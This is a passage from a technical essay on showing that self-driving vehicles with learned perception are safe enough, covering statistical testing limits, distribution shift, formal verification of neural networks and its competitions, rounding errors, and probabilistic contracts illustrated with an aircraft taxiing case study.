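A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 certainly has faults, so the prior confidence that it has none is zero, and no amount of safe operation can raise it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly concludes that, because driving software has already caused deaths, assessors should assume a failure probability above zero and aim for "safe enough" instead of perfection.

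Assessors can still apply conservative Bayesian inference if they replace "no faults" with "a failure probability below some small bound". *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes this approach, with 10⁻⁴ as one example of a bound. But the bound limits how long a period of failure-free operation assessors can predict with confidence. Even if engineers knew that the shuttle's perception component fails on one demand in 1,000, they could be 95% confident of no failures for only the next 51 demands, or about five hours. For the same confidence over a year of continuous service by one shuttle, they would need a bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

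Bishop and colleagues suggest that evidence for such a bound could come from laboratory tests, simulation, driving on closed tracks and experience with similar vehicles. Most of this evidence also comes from testing, so the 3/n rule applies to it too. They report that a strong prior could reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, but only if assessors were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target. They also note that machine learning undermines the mature methods for verifying conventional software, which would otherwise be the natural source of such confidence.

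A single failure can greatly increase the testing needed to establish confidence in a component. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. The assessors start out 90% confident that it makes a mistake in only about one decision in ten billion, and reach 95% confidence in a somewhat looser bound after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the monitor then makes one mistake and the assessors treat all mistakes alike, they need about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain their confidence. If they separate false alarms from missed dangers, they need about 10¹³ when they assume that each has some minimum probability, and no number of correct decisions is enough without that assumption.

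Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to basing confidence mainly on accumulated experience. In his talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he discusses adding up miles, phased deployment and arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and concludes that "they won't work the way you hope they will". He also considers such testing unsafe on public roads without a driver. He would rather base decisions to extend operation on the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, than on a run of miles without accidents.

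Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does. They concede that early users face a higher risk, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day and later experience reduces it. This defense is reasonable for conventional software but much weaker for the shuttle, because there is no such justified confidence in its learned perception component. The people exposed in the early years also include pedestrians, who did not choose to be early users.

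### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and are independent of each other, and that testers judge every result correctly. If 3,000 pedestrians all come from summer afternoons, the result applies only to summer afternoons. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for a program, so engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

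A lack of independence is harder to notice. Ten images of the same pedestrian are closer to one demand than to ten, and a week of good weather can make every test that week easier. Salako and Muhammad calculate how assessors' confidence changes when they allow for the possibility that successes come in runs. It rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures can be a sign that conditions have been unusually easy.

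Testers can also misjudge whether the network failed. They rely on people who draw a box around each pedestrian in an image, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that boxes can be missing, misplaced or mislabeled. If the people checking the shuttle's recordings overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, and the network misses only those pedestrians, the test will record no failures. Judging is even harder when the system acts, because nobody can observe whether a shuttle that braked would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened from the recorded data, but caution that the reconstruction depends on a model and may not be conclusive.

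An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. The National Academies point out that learning methods tend to keep their overall error rate low by doing well on common cases and sacrificing accuracy on rare ones. Suppose that one pedestrian in 500 on the shuttle's route uses a wheelchair, and that the network misses a tenth of wheelchair users but nobody else. A test of 3,000 demands would include about six wheelchair users, and the network would pass it more than half the time. That result would be correct, because the network's overall failure probability is only 2 in 10,000. Engineers have to test the network separately on wheelchair users to find the problem. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method that estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation, but each estimate needs enough data of its own.

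Distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data used for training or testing and the data the component receives in use, can make even a carefully drawn sample unrepresentative. The vehicle may enter conditions that the data hardly covered, such as heavy snow, or the data may have come from a simulator that looks different from the real world. The same kinds of cases can also occur in different proportions. For example, the National Academies describe medical imaging systems that perform worse when moved from a university hospital to one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. If a care home opened on the shuttle's route, the network's failure rate would rise without any change in the network.

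Some demands will be entirely new. The National Academies explain that a second network trained to recognize unfamiliar objects is unreliable because networks tend to learn only the features that help with their training task. The second network may therefore classify an object as familiar when it is unusual in some other way.

When engineers find a weakness in a network, they usually retrain it, which weakens the evidence they have already collected. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair to ordinary software could introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long period without failures would show that it had not. Retraining a network carries the same risk. A developer who retrains every month can therefore never complete a year-long test, unless there is separate reason to believe that each version is no worse than the last.

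### What simulation, rare-event tests and narrower conditions recover

Computers can work through demands much faster than a shuttle can meet them. Butler and Finelli showed that this speed helps little in testing a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second, because testers cannot run it much faster than real time. But they found that fast tests could in theory demonstrate very high reliability for a system that acts only occasionally. The shuttle meets a pedestrian only every six minutes. If each simulated encounter takes ten seconds of computing, 1,000 computers could simulate 3 × 10⁸ encounters in about five weeks.

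The result of simulated testing would be only as good as the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulated surroundings and the judging of results can be trusted. A simulator can produce fairly realistic inputs for the shuttle's planner, which receives a list of objects. The perception component receives images, however, and may respond differently to a simulated pedestrian than to a real one. Engineers can check the simulator against real results for common situations, but not for failures that occur once in 100 million demands, because collecting the real cases would again take 3,400 years.

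Engineers can also use importance sampling, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterward. Suppose one demand in 10,000 involves a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk. For this situation to contribute less than 10⁻⁸ to the shuttle's failure probability, the shuttle must fail in fewer than one such case in 10,000. Engineers can support that claim with 30,000 staged or simulated cases, whereas the shuttle would have to meet 300 million ordinary demands to encounter that many by chance.

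The saving depends on testers having thought of the situation and knowing how often it occurs. The remaining 9,999 demands in every 10,000 must also stay within the target, and the deliberate tests will miss any rare danger among them that nobody has identified. Salako and Muhammad also note that such methods typically require detailed data or a validated simulator.

Narrower operating conditions, such as a fixed route in daylight, include fewer kinds of situation, so a sample can cover them better. They may also produce fewer demands. If fences along the route reduced the shuttle's pedestrian demands from 10 an hour to one a day, the same target of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour would allow a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. Engineers would then need only 1.25 million tests instead of 300 million. They would have to stage or simulate these tests, since waiting for that many pedestrians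 on the fenced route would still take 3,400 years. Something also has to keep the shuttle within its approved conditions. A timetable can restrict it to daylight, but detecting fog may require another learned component, and the National Academies warn that its errors could threaten safety too.

Operators usually want to relax the restrictions later, so assessors need to know how much of the old evidence still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a numerical example in which a vehicle moves to a setting where 9% of scenarios are adverse, down from 14%. Assessors start out 80% confident in the vehicle, and 90% confident that it will do no worse in the new setting than in the old one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, their confidence is 84.4% if they have no earlier experience, and about 89.9% if they also have 1,000 failure-free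 scenarios from the old setting. Further scenarios from the old setting add very little, because the starting assumptions limit the final confidence. These figures are calculated, not measured on a real vehicle, and the 90% assumption would be difficult to defend if the new setting were harder.

Engineers can also test whether a new setting is similar enough for an earlier result to apply. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, using a simulated car that estimates its position from camera images and has to build up speed between two hills to climb out of a valley. They measured the errors in those estimates, gave each error rate a range to allow for limited data, and calculated the lowest chance of success consistent with those ranges. They then collected data in a new environment and calculated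 the probability that its error rates fell within the same ranges. This lets them state, for example, 90% confidence that the car will succeed at least 95% of the time. The confidence falls as the new environment departs from the old one. In their experiments, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones, although the simulated task is much easier than driving a shuttle among pedestrians.

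## Proving properties of a learned component

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that engineers try. Engineers specify the set and which outputs are acceptable, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network produces an acceptable output for every input in the set. If it succeeds, engineers don't need to test that property on sample inputs. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in the set that produces an unacceptable output.

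Mathematicians can prove properties of a neural network even though nobody can explain its weights, because a trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

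The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the system using this network is safe as long as y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method is to calculate the smallest and largest possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

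Splitting the inputs into two cases proves the property. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

A better kind of bound would have made the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

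h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

When we add these, the inputs cancel and y is at most 1. But straight lines also lose information. Suppose engineers want to prove that h₁ never exceeds x₁, which is true because x₂ is never negative. From the line, they can conclude only that h₁ − x₁ is at most (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2, which is 0.5 when both inputs are 0. Splitting into cases again proves the claim, since h₁ − x₁ equals −x₂ in the first case and −x₁ in the second, and neither can be positive.

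Verifiers do the same on a larger scale. They carry intervals or straight lines through a network layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, calculates a bound for each, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.

### Complete and incomplete methods

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete. In the example, it gave a correct upper limit of 2 but didn't settle whether 1.5 was also a correct limit.

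Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value exactly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Other complete methods translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver and face the same difficulty.

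A yearly competition between verifiers shows how much splitting adds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the same family of bounds with branch and bound, proved 1,982. Some of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

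### Aircraft collision avoidance and Reluplex

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had calculated its advice in advance and stored it in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

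These inputs are physical quantities, so people can write rules about them. One rule is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs. It splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. They used it to check ten such rules, four that apply to all 45 networks and six that each apply to a single network, for a total of 186 problems.

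*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so about a quarter of these seemingly reasonable statements about the networks were false.

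### What verifiers can now prove

The competition's organizers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the researchers who propose a set of problems choose its time limits. Seven tools took part in 2025. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in 1,082.

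The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Most properties for image networks concern stability, meaning the output stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's 2025 results, including a few from a second group of problems that fewer teams attempted.

| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
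| ACAS Xu | Ten rules about encounters between aircraft | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label when between one and all 150,528 input values change | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| A reduced object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the object | 61 | 0 | 72 |
| Two small vision transformers | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 125 | 0 | 200 |
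| Three traffic-sign classifiers | Same label when every pixel changes by a given amount | 0 | 43 | 45 |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The verifier handled VGG-16, which is thousands of times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but left more than a third of the problems on the small transformers unsolved. The share of problems solved also depends on which problems are in the set. The transformer set, for example, leaves out images that simple bound propagation could already handle and images for which a standard search had found a counterexample.

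In 2026 the main part grew to 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164, and vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A tool therefore gains points as long as more than 15 of every 16 answers are right, which is a low standard for proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and a false proof can escape notice.

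In 2025, 62 answers counted as wrong when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 did when a tolerance of one millionth was allowed. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose author describes its positive answers as unsound. But more rigorous tools also made mistakes. The SoundnessBench problem set contains 50 properties that are all false, with counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under the exact scoring but were penalized under the tolerant scoring.

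The choice of scoring also changed which tool won on a set of problems about small color images. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties were true, while α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples to 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19 properties. NNV came first under the exact scoring and received no points under the tolerant one. For larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

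For 2026 the organizers changed the rules so that a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof. They recorded 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 955 of them from Agate, an early version of a new tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and vibecheck had none.

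One error in more than 3,000 answers is still a useful record. A proof from a good verifier could give engineers the prior confidence they normally lack for a learned component, even if the verifier were wrong ten times as often as α,β-CROWN was in 2026. This would help only if the proved property covered everything that matters for safety. Engineers can reduce the risk of a false proof by running two independently written verifiers. Ladner and colleagues also want tools to eventually output each proof in a form that other software can check.

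### Networks inside control loops

When a network controls a vehicle, its output moves the vehicle and the new position becomes the next input, many times a second. A proof about one output does not cover this repeated interaction. To check it, a tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds the network's outputs for the whole set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in a moment later, and repeats from there. The proof succeeds if none of these sets includes an unsafe state.

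In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 control tasks. The organizers do not rank the tools. One tool, CORA, attempted 23 problems. It proved 14, found violations in seven and could not decide two.

One of CORA's proofs concerns cruise control. A car is following another at about 30 meters a second, with a gap of 79 to 100 meters, when the car in front suddenly slows. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons adjusts the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The required gap is 10 meters plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. CORA took about three seconds to prove that the gap stays above this requirement for the next five seconds.

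In another task, nine small networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another one and descending towards it, and it has to stay at least 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. CORA proved the two slowest of the four descent rates considered safe, assuming the pilot always accelerates by the middle amount the advice permits. When it assumed the least helpful permitted response, only the slowest descent was safe. Whether the same networks keep the aircraft apart therefore depends partly on how the pilot responds.

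The loop also makes loose bounds worse. Each calculated set is slightly larger than the true one, and the next step starts from the larger set. For a spacecraft docking task, CORA's sets grew so quickly that the result was inconclusive, although simulated runs looked stable. For a task of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting quantities was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

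Engineers can make the proof easier by training the network with verification in mind. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took about 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training, but just over two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer in a vehicle rounds after every step. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once.

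Even a verifier that allows for its own rounding can wrongly certify a deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the exact result can fail to contain the result that the deployed network calculates. They built five networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One recognized 98% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the eight well-known verifiers they tested wrongly certified at least two of the five networks.

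Nobody would build such a network by accident, and rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output very little. But that small change can still matter when the output is close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, in a competition where nobody was trying to exploit rounding.

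Engineers can close this gap by fixing the precision and order of operations in the vehicle and using a verifier that follows both. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, or prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error the network could produce, which requires calculating that error for the actual network. Covering every possible order of operations is harder. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a set of slides from February 2026, describes then-unpublished work on a new verifier that handles changes in order and catches the problem in these specially built networks.

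### Stable but wrong

The second gap is more serious for the shuttle. Its perception component has no full specification, so engineers cannot prove that it detects every pedestrian. Instead, they prove stability. They take an image in which the network detects a pedestrian and prove that it would still detect the pedestrian if every pixel changed slightly.

Stability is different from accuracy. A network that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly stable. If the shuttle's network misses a wheelchair user in one image, a verifier might be able to prove that it also misses that person in every similar image. Conversely, two of the three traffic-sign classifiers in the table correctly classified more than 95% of German road signs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to nearly all the stability properties.

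Some researchers count an image only if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that the label is stable. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. The networks sort images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved stability for 66% when each pixel changed by at most 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that range classified 57% correctly, and 35% were both correct and provably stable. Some of the remaining images may also be stable, because the verifier ran out of time on up to 14% of the images for some networks.

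These percentages are averages over test images. Each proof covers a small set of images similar to one test image, but the next pedestrian will produce an image outside all of those sets. To estimate how often the network would be provably right about new pedestrians, engineers still have to draw a random sample and apply the 3/n rule.

The sets are also small in physical terms. In one group of the competition's problems, a camera turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree or moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter, a distance a shuttle covers in a few millionths of a second.

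Adding a second network that generates images makes it possible to state a more meaningful property. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks that a perception network estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can produce within a given range. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems of this kind. The property is stated in terms of distance instead of pixels, but the proof covers only generated images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and someone has to show by testing that real camera images resemble them.

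Verification is more useful for a learned component whose inputs have a clear meaning. If the shuttle's planner were a small network that received speeds and positions, engineers could try to prove that it commands full braking for every pedestrian within the stopping distance, at every speed the shuttle can reach. The cruise control proof is of this type. It assumes the measured gap is correct, just as a proof about the planner would assume the list of pedestrians is correct. Combining such a proof with evidence about perception is a separate problem.

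### Proofs about programmed software

The best-known proofs about hand-written software cover much more of its behavior than proofs about learned components do. One example is the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel (the central program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow a formal description of how it should behave. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program for some processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler.

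CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the original C program prescribes, as long as the original does nothing that C leaves undefined. In 2011, a team at the University of Utah tested several compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. The few errors in CompCert were in parts that its proof did not cover at the time, and about six processor-years of testing found no wrong results from the proved parts. This is good evidence that a proof's guarantee can hold in practice.

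Both proofs depend on a specification that people were able to write. A kernel's designers decide what each function should do, and a compiler's specification follows from the rules of two programming languages. The ACAS Xu rules are similar, but there are only ten, and a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice in situations they do not cover.

One practical advantage of network verification is that it runs automatically, often in seconds or minutes, so engineers can repeat a proof after each round of retraining. The seL4 proof, by contrast, took about 20 person-years, including tool development, and changes to the code can require experts to revise the proof. Ordinary software also has automatic verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between them, in which separate programs check the evidence the verifiers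 produce.

The shuttle's programmed planner is the most suitable component for a full proof, since it has a specification and fails only once in a million demands. Even a perfect proof would prevent only that one failure, and the perception component would still miss about 1,000 pedestrians over the same million demands.

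## Deriving a guarantee for the system from its parts

A proof that the shuttle's planner brakes in time depends on the list of pedestrians being correct and the brakes working. Engineers can write such dependencies down as contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers check each component against its own contract and then derive a guarantee for the combination.

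### Two programmed components

Suppose the shuttle never exceeds 5 meters a second and runs on a dry, level road. The planner and the brakes could have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Every pedestrian in the shuttle's path appears on the list at least 10 meters ahead | It commands full braking while the pedestrian is still at least 8 meters ahead |
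| Brakes | The command arrives while the pedestrian is at least 6 meters ahead | The shuttle stops before it reaches the pedestrian |

The planner's guarantee implies the brakes' assumption, because 8 meters is more than 6. Under the composition rule, if the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption, the pair satisfies the second component's guarantee whenever the first component's assumption holds. The shuttle therefore stops for every pedestrian who appears on the list at least 10 meters ahead. Nobody has to analyze the planner and the brakes together to reach this conclusion, which would still hold with weaker brakes that need 7 meters.

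The rule needs more care in a control loop, where each component's output eventually affects its own input. In the usual form, as Rushby describes it, component A guarantees p if B delivers q, and B guarantees q if A delivers p. The pair then guarantees both p and q "under various technical conditions". These conditions prevent a circular argument, for example by letting each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier.

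### A guarantee that holds only with some probability

The shuttle's perception component should guarantee the planner's assumption, but it misses 1 demand in 1,000. Engineers can still give it a probabilistic contract. As *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines it, such a contract holds with probability p if executions that satisfy the assumption also satisfy the guarantee with probability p. The shuttle can fail only if at least one of its three components does, so its failure probability per demand is at most

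10⁻³ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.0011 × 10⁻³.

This limit is valid even if the components tend to fail together, but it is 100,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸.

The system now also has a weaker kind of guarantee. The planner's contract covers every allowed list, but the perception component's contract covers only a particular mix of demands, and the probability in it changes if more wheelchair users start crossing the road. The perception contract also doesn't cover what happens after a miss, which may last for only one camera image or until the shuttle hits someone.

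One response is to write a looser contract that the network can meet more often. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which give a set of acceptable estimates for each true state of the vehicle. The network's estimates have to stay inside the set, and the controller has to keep the vehicle safe for every estimate in it. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. But if an estimate falls outside the set, the contract again gives no measure of the danger.

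### An aircraft on a taxiway

To calculate what happens after a network makes a wrong estimate, engineers need to know which mistakes it makes and how the rest of the system responds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) makes this calculation for an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to the centerline, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft has to stay within 8 meters of the centerline and point within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

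They first divided the taxiway into five bands, each about 3 meters wide, and the possible headings into left, straight and right. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it confused one band or heading with another. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
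| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, TaxiNet classifies a straight heading as left with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the model, so the size of the network no longer matters.

The controller and the aircraft follow simple programmed rules. If the estimates are "center band" and "pointing left", the controller turns right. If the aircraft was actually pointing straight ahead, it then moves one band to the right and points right.

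Suppose the aircraft starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. If we multiply the probabilities of the estimates in each combination, then add the products for combinations that lead to the same command, we get a 0.614 chance of steering straight, 0.266 of turning right and 0.121 of turning left. Most of the right turns happen because TaxiNet wrongly estimates that the aircraft is pointing left.

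After a right turn, the controller should turn back. With probability 0.199 it steers straight instead, which takes the aircraft into the outermost band, and with probability 0.172 it then steers straight again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091.

The corresponding route on the left adds less than 0.0001, so the aircraft has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called PRISM to follow all such routes automatically. One calculation covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

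The network in this case study is now old, and it chose the correct band for only 62% of images and the correct heading for 70%. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) treats TaxiNet as an early baseline and notes that it cannot determine where the aircraft is on the airport. But the method is still in use, and later researchers have addressed some of its weaknesses.

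### When the light changes

The 2023 table combined images taken in bright and dark conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues separated the two conditions and found that TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centered and pointing straight ahead in the dark, TaxiNet read it as pointing left in 621 images and read it correctly in 499.

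They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each. An error means that the aircraft strays too far or turns too sharply. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Worst-case probability of an error |
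|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Combined data | Combined data | 30.7% |

The combined data overstate the danger in bright light tenfold and greatly understate it in the dark. The order of the stretches also matters, because the aircraft begins the second stretch wherever it ended the first.

Operators may not know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore give a rule that covers any order. Engineers look for a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be. From any start that meets this condition, each kind of stretch must have an error probability of at most ε. If no error occurs, the aircraft's likely positions at the end must meet the condition again. The probability of an error during k stretches is then at most

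1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For example, suppose the aircraft has only two possible positions. A stretch that begins in the first has a 20% chance of an error, and one that begins in the second has a 10% chance. The condition is that neither position has a probability above 70%. In the worst case, the aircraft has a 70% chance of starting in the first position, so ε is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.17. Watson and colleagues give a limit of 0.15 for the same numbers, but the worst case exceeds it. With their figures for how the aircraft moves between the two positions, the condition holds again after each stretch, so the chance of an error over two stretches is at most 31%.

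For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark stretches, a condition was found with ε = 0.306. This gives a limit of 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten, which is correct but of little use. In bright light alone, ε could be 0.01, which gives a limit of just under 10% for ten stretches.

The second case study is a simulated model race car that estimates its position from 21 lidar distances. The conditions are kinds of track segment, and the car fails if it hits the edge or does not finish a segment within 30 steps. When the car was likely to start in a good position, its worst-case failure probability was 0 for four straight segments, 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. It was 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and then a left turn, even though that sequence has only one left turn. A failure probability measured for left turns alone would therefore be misleading,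 because the probability depends heavily on where the previous segment leaves the car.

For any sequence of right turns and straights, the general rule gives an ε of 0.13 per segment, which limits the failure probability over four segments to 43%. The actual calculation for four right turns gave 6.9%, so the rule can be very pessimistic. Allowing left turns raises ε to 0.74. Watson and colleagues advise taking all these probabilities "with a grain of salt", because both models greatly simplify how the vehicles move.

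### Testing the assumptions

These calculations draw an independent error from the table at every step. On a real taxiway, glare that causes the network to misread one image will probably still be there in the next. The two misreadings that take the aircraft off the taxiway would then tend to occur together, and the real probability could be much higher than 0.9%.

In one version of the system in the 2023 study, a check rejects 17.9% of the images, and the aircraft aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But fog could cause all ten rejections, so the actual probability could be higher.

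*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to avoid assuming that errors at different steps are independent. One is to require much higher confidence at each step. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, engineers need 99.95% at each one. This remains valid when errors persist from step to step, but the resulting error bounds are often too loose to be useful.

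The other approach treats a whole run as one observation. In its simplest form, engineers record 99 runs, take the largest error in each, and sort these errors by size. The errors in a new run under the same conditions have at least a 95% chance of all staying within the 95th smallest of these. Geng and colleagues tighten such limits by setting them separately for different states of the vehicle, since, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed. They then calculate every state the vehicle could reach with errors inside the limits. In tests on a simulated car climbing out of a valley and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this produced much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method. But because each run counts only once, guaranteeing a very low failure probability again requires a very large number of runs.

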